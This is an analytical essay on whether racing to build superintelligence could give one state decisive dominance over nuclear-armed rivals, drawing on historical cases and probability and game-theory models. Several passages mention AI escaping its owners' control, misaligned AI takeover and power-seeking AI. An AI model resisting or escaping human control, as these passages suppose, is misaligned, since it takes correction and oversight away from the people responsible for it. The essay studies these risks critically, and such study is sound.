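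In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) criticise both camps. They count only ten cases since 1945 in which a state backed a demand for change with an explicit or tacit nuclear threat, and judge about 30 per cent of them successful. The plausible successes are the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which both sides got something, and a Soviet threat in 1969 that helped bring China into talks about their border. They think a larger arsenal gives no advantage when both sides have large forces that can survive an attack.

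Downes and Glaser also argue that an advantage might matter if it comes as a surprise. In most crises, each government already knows the other's strength and has decided to stand firm anyway, so strength doesn't predict who will win. But Japan went to war without knowing that atomic bombs would exist, and had to reconsider when one destroyed Hiroshima. Their revised article, which *Security Studies* published in June 2026, keeps this distinction. It suggests that a rival would be more likely to give in to an AI-designed weapon it hadn't expected than to a slowly growing gap in GDP, which it would see coming.

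### Sanctions and conventional force

Sanctions are the most direct way to turn wealth into pressure. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, 2007) counts about a third of sanctions campaigns since the First World War as at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the goal was a modest change of policy, and about a fifth when it was to stop a military adventure. Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five as successes. In most of the rest, he thought that force had decided the outcome or that the target had never really conceded.

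Economic pressure has a worse record against nuclear states. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests and had lifted most of them by the end of 2001, though neither country had disarmed. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, but Russian troops were still in Ukraine three years later. On the podcast, Winter-Levy describes the record of economic sanctions, cyberattacks and information operations against nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

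Wealth can also buy conventional forces. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Nuno Monteiro argues that nuclear weapons ensure a state's survival against a sole superpower, however strong the superpower's army. A weak state that the superpower threatens therefore has a strong reason to get the bomb, and the superpower has a strong reason to attack before it does. The American wars since 1989 against Iraq, Serbia, Afghanistan and Libya fit the argument, since none of those states had nuclear weapons. Monteiro also thinks that other major powers with secure arsenals don't need to match the superpower's army, so the superpower's lead can last a long time without a war over it. Such a lead is hegemony, and most of the book is about how a hegemon should behave.

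Overwhelming strength does not guarantee victory, even against opponents without nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had unquestioned technological dominance over North Vietnam and the Taliban but lost to both.

A state can still use conventional force to take things that a nuclear-armed rival wouldn't start a nuclear war to keep. *Threading the Needle* (2025) cites Elbridge Colby's argument that China could seize Taiwan quickly, and that Taiwan's partners could then decide that reversing this was not worth it. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* discusses the same tactic in Russia's intervention in Ukraine, where Russia's nuclear weapons discouraged others from resisting. After a quick seizure, the attacker only has to deter a counterattack, while the victim's partners have to force it to withdraw. A leading state with most of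 the world's factories could do this more easily than any other, and its rival might lose islands, bases and friendly governments one at a time.

### North Korea

The economic gap between North Korea and its enemies is the largest between any adversaries. Winter-Levy gives the United States and South Korea a combined 1,000-fold advantage, which is about right. The Bank of Korea estimated the North's 2023 national income at roughly 41 trillion won, or $31 billion. The American and South Korean economies together produced about $29.5 trillion, some 940 times as much. The estimate for the North is rough because its government publishes hardly any economic data, but even a large error would leave a gap several times wider than the 100-fold gap that Sytsma treats as extreme.

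In 2016 and 2017 the UN Security Council banned most of North Korea's exports. The Bank of Korea estimated that in 2018 the country's exports fell by 86 per cent and its economy shrank by 4 per cent. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close his main nuclear complex in exchange for relief from the sanctions that hurt most. President Trump wanted more, and they parted without a deal. In 2022 North Korea passed a law that Kim said made its nuclear status irreversible. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

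The pressure may have helped with smaller demands. North Korea released three American prisoners in 2018 and didn't test an intercontinental missile between late 2017 and early 2022. A government that thinks its survival depends on its weapons can make concessions on many other issues.

North Korea's resistance has depended on more than nuclear weapons. It had none when it seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Washington still had to negotiate for 11 months to free the crew. Its artillery can hit Seoul, and China has never wanted it to collapse. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. If one country produced 80 per cent of world output, a rival might have fewer such supporters.

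### The atomic monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its economy was also almost three times as large as the Soviet Union's in 1950, by Angus Maddison's estimates. The United States still did not gain control over the Soviet Union, which suggests that a technological and economic lead does not automatically bring control.

The Soviet Union conceded very little while only the United States had the bomb. At the London foreign ministers' meeting in September 1945, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, but Vyacheslav Molotov joked about it and conceded nothing. Stalin kept control of Poland, Romania and Bulgaria. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control and to give up its own bombs once inspections were working. The Soviets refused because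 they would have had to stop their programme while the Americans still had bombs. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviets blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but an airlift of food and coal kept the city going until Stalin ended the blockade.

Stalin withdrew Soviet troops from northern Iran in 1946, after American and UN pressure. Iran had also promised him an oil concession, which its parliament later refused to approve, so the American atomic bomb may have played no part in his decision.

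The years of the American nuclear monopoly are limited evidence of what such a lead can achieve. The United States had few bombs, while the Red Army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American leaders rarely made explicit nuclear threats, so the record partly reflects what they were unwilling to try. A more ruthless government with the same lead might have gained more. But according to the race argument, the lead itself would be decisive, and Stalin behaved as if it wasn't. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

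The United States got more by spending money. It gave Western Europe about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952, and most of the recipients became its allies. Poland and Czechoslovakia were also interested in the plan, but Stalin made them refuse.

### Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine is the closest thing to an example of richer countries buying a nuclear arsenal. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory, the third-largest number in the world. Ukraine badly needed help, as its prices rose about a hundredfold in 1993 and its economy shrank by more than a fifth the following year.

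In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money for dismantling missiles and silos, and help with its economy. That December, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They didn't promise to defend it. The last warheads left in 1996.

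Ukraine had less reason to refuse payment for giving up its nuclear weapons than China would have. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain control of the weapons, and its leaders wanted Western recognition for their new state. China's leaders control their arsenal and have no such need for recognition, so they would ask a far higher price.

Ukraine's experience also makes another disarmament deal less likely. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow its leader. Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States offer other countries non-interference and a share of the benefits if they give up superintelligence or missiles. Any government that received this offer would know what had happened to Ukraine and Libya.

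### The Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 although nobody had attacked it and it still had well over 20,000 nuclear warheads. The CIA estimated that in the 1980s the country was spending 15 to 17 per cent of its output on its armed forces, more than twice the American share, while its economic growth had slowed almost to nothing. The price of oil, its main export, roughly halved in 1986.

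Rivals of the Soviet Union, and later of Russia, could buy concessions that they would never have got by threats. In September 1990 West Germany agreed to pay 12 billion marks and lend another 3 billion interest-free, mainly to bring home and rehouse the Soviet troops in East Germany. United Germany stayed in NATO. Between 1993 and 2013 the United States also bought uranium from about 20,000 dismantled Russian warheads and used it as fuel in power stations. Russia still had enough warheads left to deter anyone.

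It is less clear that outside pressure caused the Soviet collapse. The CIA thought that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown for a decade, which doesn't fit the popular story that an American arms build-up bankrupted Moscow. Stephen Kotkin, in *Armageddon Averted* (2001), stresses that the Soviet leadership still had enormous forces it could have used to hold the country together, and that Gorbachev's reforms undermined the ruling Communist Party. A more repressive government might have survived a much deeper decline, as North Korea's did in the 1990s during a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

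Nuclear weapons can threaten foreign countries, but they are no use against a government's own citizens and officials. South Africa secretly had six nuclear bombs when its government decided to negotiate an end to apartheid under pressure from domestic protests and foreign sanctions. A leading country that looked far better to live in could put the same kind of pressure on a rival without threatening anyone.

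Russia in the 1990s is also the best evidence of how much independence a poor nuclear power keeps. It lost most of its influence abroad, but no other state seriously tried to dictate what it did at home. In 1999, after the rouble had crashed, the American economy was about 49 times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates. That year NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic and bombed Serbia, all over Russian objections. When the Russian army went back into Chechnya that autumn, Western governments protested but did little to stop it.

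### How wealth could still turn into control

These cases suggest five ways for the leader to use its wealth. The first three lead most naturally to winning in the sense of hegemony or a veto over the rival's AI, while the last two aim at monopoly.

| What the leader does | The most it could plausibly achieve | What the rival could do |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the rival depend on its AI | Hegemony, or a veto if the rival has no good AI of its own | Use worse AI from elsewhere |
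| Buys concessions | A veto | Take the money but keep the means to start again |
| Draws away the rival's allies | Hegemony | Offer them protection, or use force before they leave |
| Outspends the rival until its arsenal decays | Monopoly, if the rival is poor | Spend only on weapons that can survive |
| Pays for a disarming attack later | Monopoly | Enlarge or hide its arsenal, or bargain early |

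If a rival's hospitals, banks and power grid ran on the leader's AI, the leader could threaten to switch them off. Such dependence gives the leader the most leverage over countries that have neither leading AI nor nuclear weapons. Leicht warns that these countries could end up "subject to the whims and wishes of the powerful". He also describes an American executive order that lets the government use new frontier models for up to 30 days before anyone else.

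The threat to cut off a rival is strongest before the leader carries it out. Afterward, the rival has good reason to find a substitute, and the leader has used up its leverage. China is already preparing for a cutoff by building its own models and chips. If the leader also restricted access to its AI to keep its lead, the rival would not develop the dependence that the leader wanted to exploit.

Davidson raises the possibility in his Forethought article that a single American company with the best AI could charge monopoly prices for it, and that American firms might eventually buy up most of the world's factories. But ownership of a factory depends on the government of the country it is in. In 2023 Russia took control of the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg, and neither company's home country could do much about it. A nuclear-armed government that seized foreign factories could expect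 lawsuits and sanctions, but an invasion would be unlikely.

Paying the rival may be the most promising option for a very rich leader. In the scenario at the start of this section, 1 per cent of the leader's income would equal a tenth of the rival's. Few governments have ever received an offer that large. If the leader asked only for limits on the most dangerous AI in return, it could afford to pay generously, and both sides might prefer the deal to a crisis.

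Neither side can be sure the other will keep a deal. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, then the deal collapsed amid accusations that North Korea had a secret uranium programme. By then the reactors were far behind schedule. Instalments help because each side can stop if the other cheats. They work better for limits the leader can check, such as the number of large data centres, than for a promise never to do certain research.

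The United States gained most of its present influence by drawing away its rivals' allies, and a richer leading state could offer them more. The rival's nuclear arsenal would do little to prevent this, since no government can credibly threaten nuclear war over a neighbour's trade deal. But the rival might use conventional force. Russia seized Crimea after protests drove out a Ukrainian president who had rejected an agreement with the European Union. A rival that is losing its last allies might be more dangerous than one with a secure sphere of influence.

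A state can keep a nuclear deterrent without matching its enemy's spending, although the idea of outspending a rival recalls the Soviet case. The table uses spending estimates for 2024 from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, an advocacy group, and these are uncertain, especially for North Korea.

| Country | Spending on nuclear weapons | Share of output | Share if the cost rose tenfold |
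|---|---|---|---|
| China | $12.5 billion | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Russia | $8.1 billion | 0.4% | 4% |
| North Korea | $0.6 billion | 2% | 20% |

If AI-enabled sensors and interceptors made it ten times as expensive to keep an arsenal safe, China could easily afford it. Russia would struggle, because it already spends heavily on its other forces, and North Korea couldn't afford it. Whether a rival can pay depends only on its own income, not on the leader's share of world output.

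Russia neglected its nuclear forces so badly that its missile submarines made no deterrent patrols in 2002. Lieber and Press calculated in 2006 that an American first strike might destroy its whole arsenal. After those years of neglect, Russia used its oil income to build new submarines and missiles. The United States had had its best chance of disarming Russia since the early Cold War and didn't take it. A leading state that wanted a nuclear monopoly would have to be willing to act during such a period.

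The last option is to spend the money on finding and destroying the rival's weapons, however long it takes. A country with 80 per cent of world output could afford far more satellites and interceptors than any government could today. The leader would be building on its own territory and in orbit, so it would be the rival that had to use compellence, to make the leader stop. Russia objected when the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 but couldn't prevent it.

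But the rival would be fighting for its survival, which puts it in the bottom row of the first table, and its threats would be more believable than Moscow's were in 2002. Davidson leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily to stop one country from pulling ahead. A rival that expected to be defenceless in ten years would have its strongest bargaining position now, while its missiles could still reach their targets. It could demand limits on interceptors in return for not escalating, and the richest country would have to decide how much risk to accept by refusing.

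## Whether having several routes makes the argument stronger

Having several routes to dominance makes success more likely than having one, so someone who doubts one route can still rely on the others. If submarines turn out to be too hard to find, hacking might keep them from firing, and if hacking fails, the leader might still outgrow everyone else. Aschenbrenner reasons this way, moving from sensors to drones to interceptors within a few paragraphs. How much the extra routes help depends on whether they can all fail for the same reason.

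### Alternatives and steps

A disjunctive argument offers several routes to its conclusion, any one of which is enough. A burglar can get into a house by the door, a window or the cellar, and each extra way in makes a break-in more likely. In a conjunctive argument, every step has to hold. To rob a safe, the burglar must get in, find the safe and open it, and each extra step makes the theft less likely.

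The case for racing needs only one route to work, but every step in that route has to succeed. The route must also achieve every part of the goal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) counts an advantage as decisive only if it works "across all levers of power" and lasts indefinitely, so an advantage that only won wars, or lasted only a few years, would not qualify.

The disarming strike has the most steps. If an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of defeating each of silos, mobile launchers, submarines and launch on warning, its chance of defeating all four is only 66 per cent, and it has to do so against every nuclear rival. At the same odds, the chance of disarming two rivals is 43 per cent, and three rivals 28 per cent. These figures are probably too low, because a sensor that found Chinese submarines might well find Russian ones. If a strike that worked against one rival always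 worked against the others, the chance would stay at 66 per cent.

### Four routes at even odds

As an illustration, suppose there are four routes to dominance, each with three steps, and each step has a 50 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones do. A single route then has a 12.5 per cent chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.875^4, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 41 per cent.

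If all four routes share one step, they all fail when that step fails, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.75^4), or 34 per cent. If they share two steps, the chance is 0.25 × (1 − 0.5^4), or 23 per cent.

| Steps that all routes share | One route | Four routes | Ten routes | Most that any number of routes can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 41% | 74% | 100% |
| One | 12.5% | 34% | 47% | 50% |
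| Two | 12.5% | 23% | 25% | 25% |

The limit in the last column holds for any probabilities. The probability of reaching dominance is the probability that the shared steps hold, multiplied by the probability that at least one route works if they do. The second factor can't exceed 1, so the product can't exceed the probability of any single step that all the routes share.

Supporters of racing can object that multiplying a long row of doubtful steps makes anything look unlikely. This is a good objection when the steps have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that superintelligence is so powerful that every step has a 90 per cent chance, and otherwise every step has only a 10 per cent chance. Each step still averages 50 per cent, but a three-step route now works 36.5 per cent of the time, almost three times as often as if the steps were independent. With four such routes, at least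 one works about 50 per cent of the time, and adding more would hardly help. The argument then rests mainly on how powerful superintelligence will be, rather than on the number of routes.

The common cause also has to help with every step. A more powerful AI would be better at finding submarines, but it wouldn't be easier to control.

### What every route needs

Four steps turn up in all the routes, though they don't demand the same thing each time.

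| Shared step | For a disarming attack | For outgrowth and lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting lead | Until the weapons are ready and the leader has used them | Until the leader's advantage sustains itself, probably years |
| AI that stays under its owner's control | Throughout | Throughout |
| A rival that does not act in time | Until the attack | For longer, while it can watch the gap grow |
| Leaders willing to use the advantage | To start a war, probably a nuclear one | To withhold technology from friends and customers for years |

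The routes depend only partly on the same assumption about the leader's head start, because a cyberweapon might need a lead of months and outgrowing rivals economically might need one of years. But if the lead is too short for the quickest route, every route fails.

Controlling the AI is the step that the routes share most completely. Barnett and Scher describe two ways to lose control. Making an AI pursue its makers' goals may be too hard, or it may be easy but a rushed project may still get it wrong. An AI that escaped control might dominate the world, but the state that built it would not have won. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this risk. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043.

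Whether a rival would act in time is harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over apparently harmless data centres. The RAND paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also casts doubt on either country's ability to carry out threats of sabotage. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that adversaries might accept the same risk to protect their sovereignty.

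A prediction that a rival will attack also depends on several conditions all being met. The rival has to notice the project, believe it is dangerous, have the means to stop it and dare to use them. The first premise in Delaney's version is that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. That disempowerment includes losing its position as a great power, so fear of being outgrown could be enough to provoke an attack.

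Leaders might also have the advantage but not use it. For example, Barnett and Scher suggest that a government might hold back because it fears abuses of power, or because it finds the necessary measures too invasive to be politically possible.

If each of the four steps has a 90 per cent chance, given that the others have held, the whole argument can't be more than 66 per cent likely. At 70 per cent each, the limit is 24 per cent.

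Critics of racing can misuse this arithmetic. Barnett and Scher list seven failures that they say would each stop an American project from reaching its goals. Multiplying a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each one would give the project a 48 per cent chance of avoiding all seven. But the seven overlap, since sabotage appears under both war and the failure to gain a decisive advantage. And one of them, terrorists getting hold of a dangerous model, would be a disaster but might not stop the United States from dominating China.

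Critics of racing also argue from several alternatives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller shocks, and a gradual handover of power to machines. They say that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. They admit that all five assume a large increase in AI capability, but answer that supporters of racing assume it too. That is a fair answer, because a premise both sides accept doesn't weaken the argument between them. Supporters of racing can't give the same answer about their assumptions that AI can be controlled or that a rival will stay passive, because their critics dispute both.

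### One disarming plan or three routes

Counterforce, missile defence and paralysis of the command system work better as layers of one plan than as alternatives. Suppose the rival has 600 warheads. Used alone, a first strike that destroys 95 per cent of them leaves 30, a cyberattack that keeps half the crews from receiving orders leaves 300, and a defence that stops 90 per cent lets 60 through. Used together, with each layer working as well as it would alone, they let through an average of 1.5. The chance that nothing gets through is about 21 per cent, compared with 4 per cent without the cyberattack. Each layer reduces how well the others need to work, so it would be unfair to reject any of them because it can't disarm a rival by itself.

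But the layers could interfere with one another. All three have to be ready on the same day, so the plan takes as long as its slowest part. A software update could close off the hackers' access while the interceptors are still being tested. If the rival discovers the intrusion, it will disperse its launchers and make the first strike harder. The layers may also rely on the same satellites. Because each surviving submarine carries many warheads, an average of 1.5 arriving warheads may mean that usually none arrive and occasionally dozens do.

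Counting the three routes as one plan weakens the pro-race argument only slightly if the plan is more likely to work than any of its parts alone. In the example with one shared step, each route has a 25 per cent chance once that step holds. Replacing three of the routes with a single plan that has a 50 per cent chance lowers the total from 34 to 31 per cent. But it would be double counting to credit the plan with its combined strength and also list its parts as three fallbacks. Missile defence, for example, is already in use against any submarine the first strike misses, so it isn't a separate fallback.

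Economic outgrowth and technological lock-in are also closer to one plan than two, because outgrowth creates the lead and lock-in keeps followers from closing it. This leaves about two separate routes, and even these can become one if the leader uses its wealth to pay for the disarming weapons. The example also assumes that all the routes end in the same kind of victory, which they may not.

### The conditions in "The Manhattan Trap"

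Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermined existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. The advantage would also have to hold against every plausible coalition of other militaries and AI systems. They don't claim that this will happen, but they conclude that racing would be extremely dangerous if the conditions were met.

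The first condition rules out a slow economic path. Katzke and Futerman think that losing states would see a gradual defeat coming and intervene, and that the technology would spread in the meantime. Davidson and Sytsma show how a gradual lead could widen anyway, but neither analysis includes military intervention. So whether this condition holds depends partly on what the rival does.

Their strongest argument is a dilemma: a rival that can steal the American project's work can keep pace, and one that can't may attack. A government could escape the dilemma if its rival didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or the rival might choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be too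 close to leave time for safety.

The dilemma leaves out some cases. A rival might steal an old model that doesn't help enough and still not dare to attack. An intelligence explosion inside existing data centres could also be over before anyone outside understood it. The dilemma therefore makes an uncontested win less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Their point about control is harder to answer, because it connects two of the shared steps. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, which leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the state keeps control 50 per cent of the time if progress is fast and 90 per cent if it is slow. Multiplying the average chance of control, 70 per cent, by the 50 per cent chance of fast progress gives a 35 per cent chance that the state becomes dominant and keeps control. The correct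 figure is 25 per cent, because only fast progress leads to dominance, and the chance of keeping control in that case is 50 per cent.

A third barrier is the concentration of power inside the winning state. The few people who controlled the AI would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. This is a reason not to want victory, but it wouldn't prevent it, since a dictatorship can dominate its rivals too.

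Katzke and Futerman recognise that a state might build superintelligence anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. But the 20 per cent depends on what China expects the United States to do, and an agreement that both sides could verify might bring it below 10 per cent.

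They model this as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does. Each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is greater than 1/9.

The result depends heavily on the value of racing while the rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it from 4 to 3 to reflect their doubts about a decisive advantage, which makes it equal to the value of mutual restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their table, racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better (1 against 0) if the rival races. A state following the table would therefore still race unless it was certain that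 its rival would hold back. The case for restraint holds only if racing while the rival holds back is worth less than mutual restraint, or if one side's restraint influences the other. They go on to argue the second.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from the opposite end and asks why states would race even if they expected to lose by it. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader, and the payoffs are:

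Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose a working AGI is worth V, has probability π of doing what its makers intend, and costs I to deploy. The follower gets a share S of the value, and a global catastrophe would cause each player a loss of D. Because a player faces the same loss whether leading or following, each will deploy once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deploying is worth the risk only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the values of V between these thresholds the suicide region.

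He notes that in a nuclear standoff, waiting means survival, so the damage from war deters a first strike. He drops this deterrent from the AGI race and sets S at about zero, on the grounds that AGI will give the leader absolute domination in every field, leaving "no credible threat of a second strike". The model therefore assumes that the winner takes all and can't be evidence for that claim.

The formulas can still show how much depends on that assumption. The table uses invented values of 10 for I, 100 for D and 50 per cent for π.

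| Follower's share (S) | Players deploy once V passes | Deploying is worth the risk once V passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 120 |
| 25% | 40 | 160 |
| 40% | 100 | 200 |
| 50% | Never | 240 |

The suicide region disappears when the follower's share reaches about 45 per cent. Tan proposes raising the share through a treaty that divides the profits of AGI. A secure nuclear arsenal would partly do this without a treaty, because the follower would keep its government and territory. How much this raises the share depends on how much a country values independence compared with income. If independence were worth only a quarter of the prize, the model would still predict a reckless race, so nuclear deterrence doesn't remove the danger Tan describes.

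The model also assumes that the race has already begun. Each player compares deploying first only with its rival deploying first, not with neither deploying. Tan contrasts this with a RAND model of the choice before a race begins. In that model, restraint by both sides can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first.

### Weapons nobody has imagined

Supporters of racing can answer all of this by saying that superintelligence will find routes that nobody has listed. Even Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, write that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

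In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. He doubts that anyone can reason usefully about something that is inconceivable by definition. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right that ignorance doesn't justify a probability of zero, but it doesn't justify a high one either.

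The historical record offers one way to make a rough estimate of the chance of such an invention. As far as anyone knows, no invention in the past 60 years has permanently taken away a major power's ability to retaliate. That is weaker evidence against a future one than it sounds, because if the chance were 1 per cent a year, 60 years would still pass without one 55 per cent of the time. At that rate, a century of research would produce one 63 per cent of the time, and superintelligence might do a century of research in a decade.

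But the leader has to make the discovery while it is ahead. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead contains five years of normal research. If each of those years has a 1 per cent chance of producing the discovery, the total chance is about 5 per cent. A three-year lead gives 26 per cent. The 1 per cent is a guess, and AI might be better at this kind of invention than at research in general. The leader would also have to build the weapon before the rival caught up.

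*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives a reason to think that surprises would favour the attacker. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. A country therefore couldn't redesign its deterrent quickly enough to counter a weapon it had just learned about. It could disperse its forces or raise their alert level much faster, though that might not help against something entirely new. Unknown inventions could also help defenders, by making submarines quieter or launchers easier to hide.

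The Modern War Institute essay on "wonder weapons" quotes a comparison in which a state that alone has superintelligence is "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". The Spanish had steel, horses and guns that the Aztecs had never seen, so the comparison does show what unfamiliar technology can do. But the Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies, smallpox killed much of the Aztec population during the war, and the Aztecs had no way to retaliate against Spain.

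An unknown weapon would also need the shared steps. In the example with one shared step, adding a fifth route that was certain to work once that step held would raise the total from 34 to 50 per cent, and no further discovery could raise it higher. Relying on a weapon nobody has thought of may even lower that limit, because the more capable an AI has to be to find one, the harder it is to believe that a government would decide how to use it. Rendall and colleagues think people would have as much chance of controlling a superintelligence determined to resist them as small children would have of controlling an adult.
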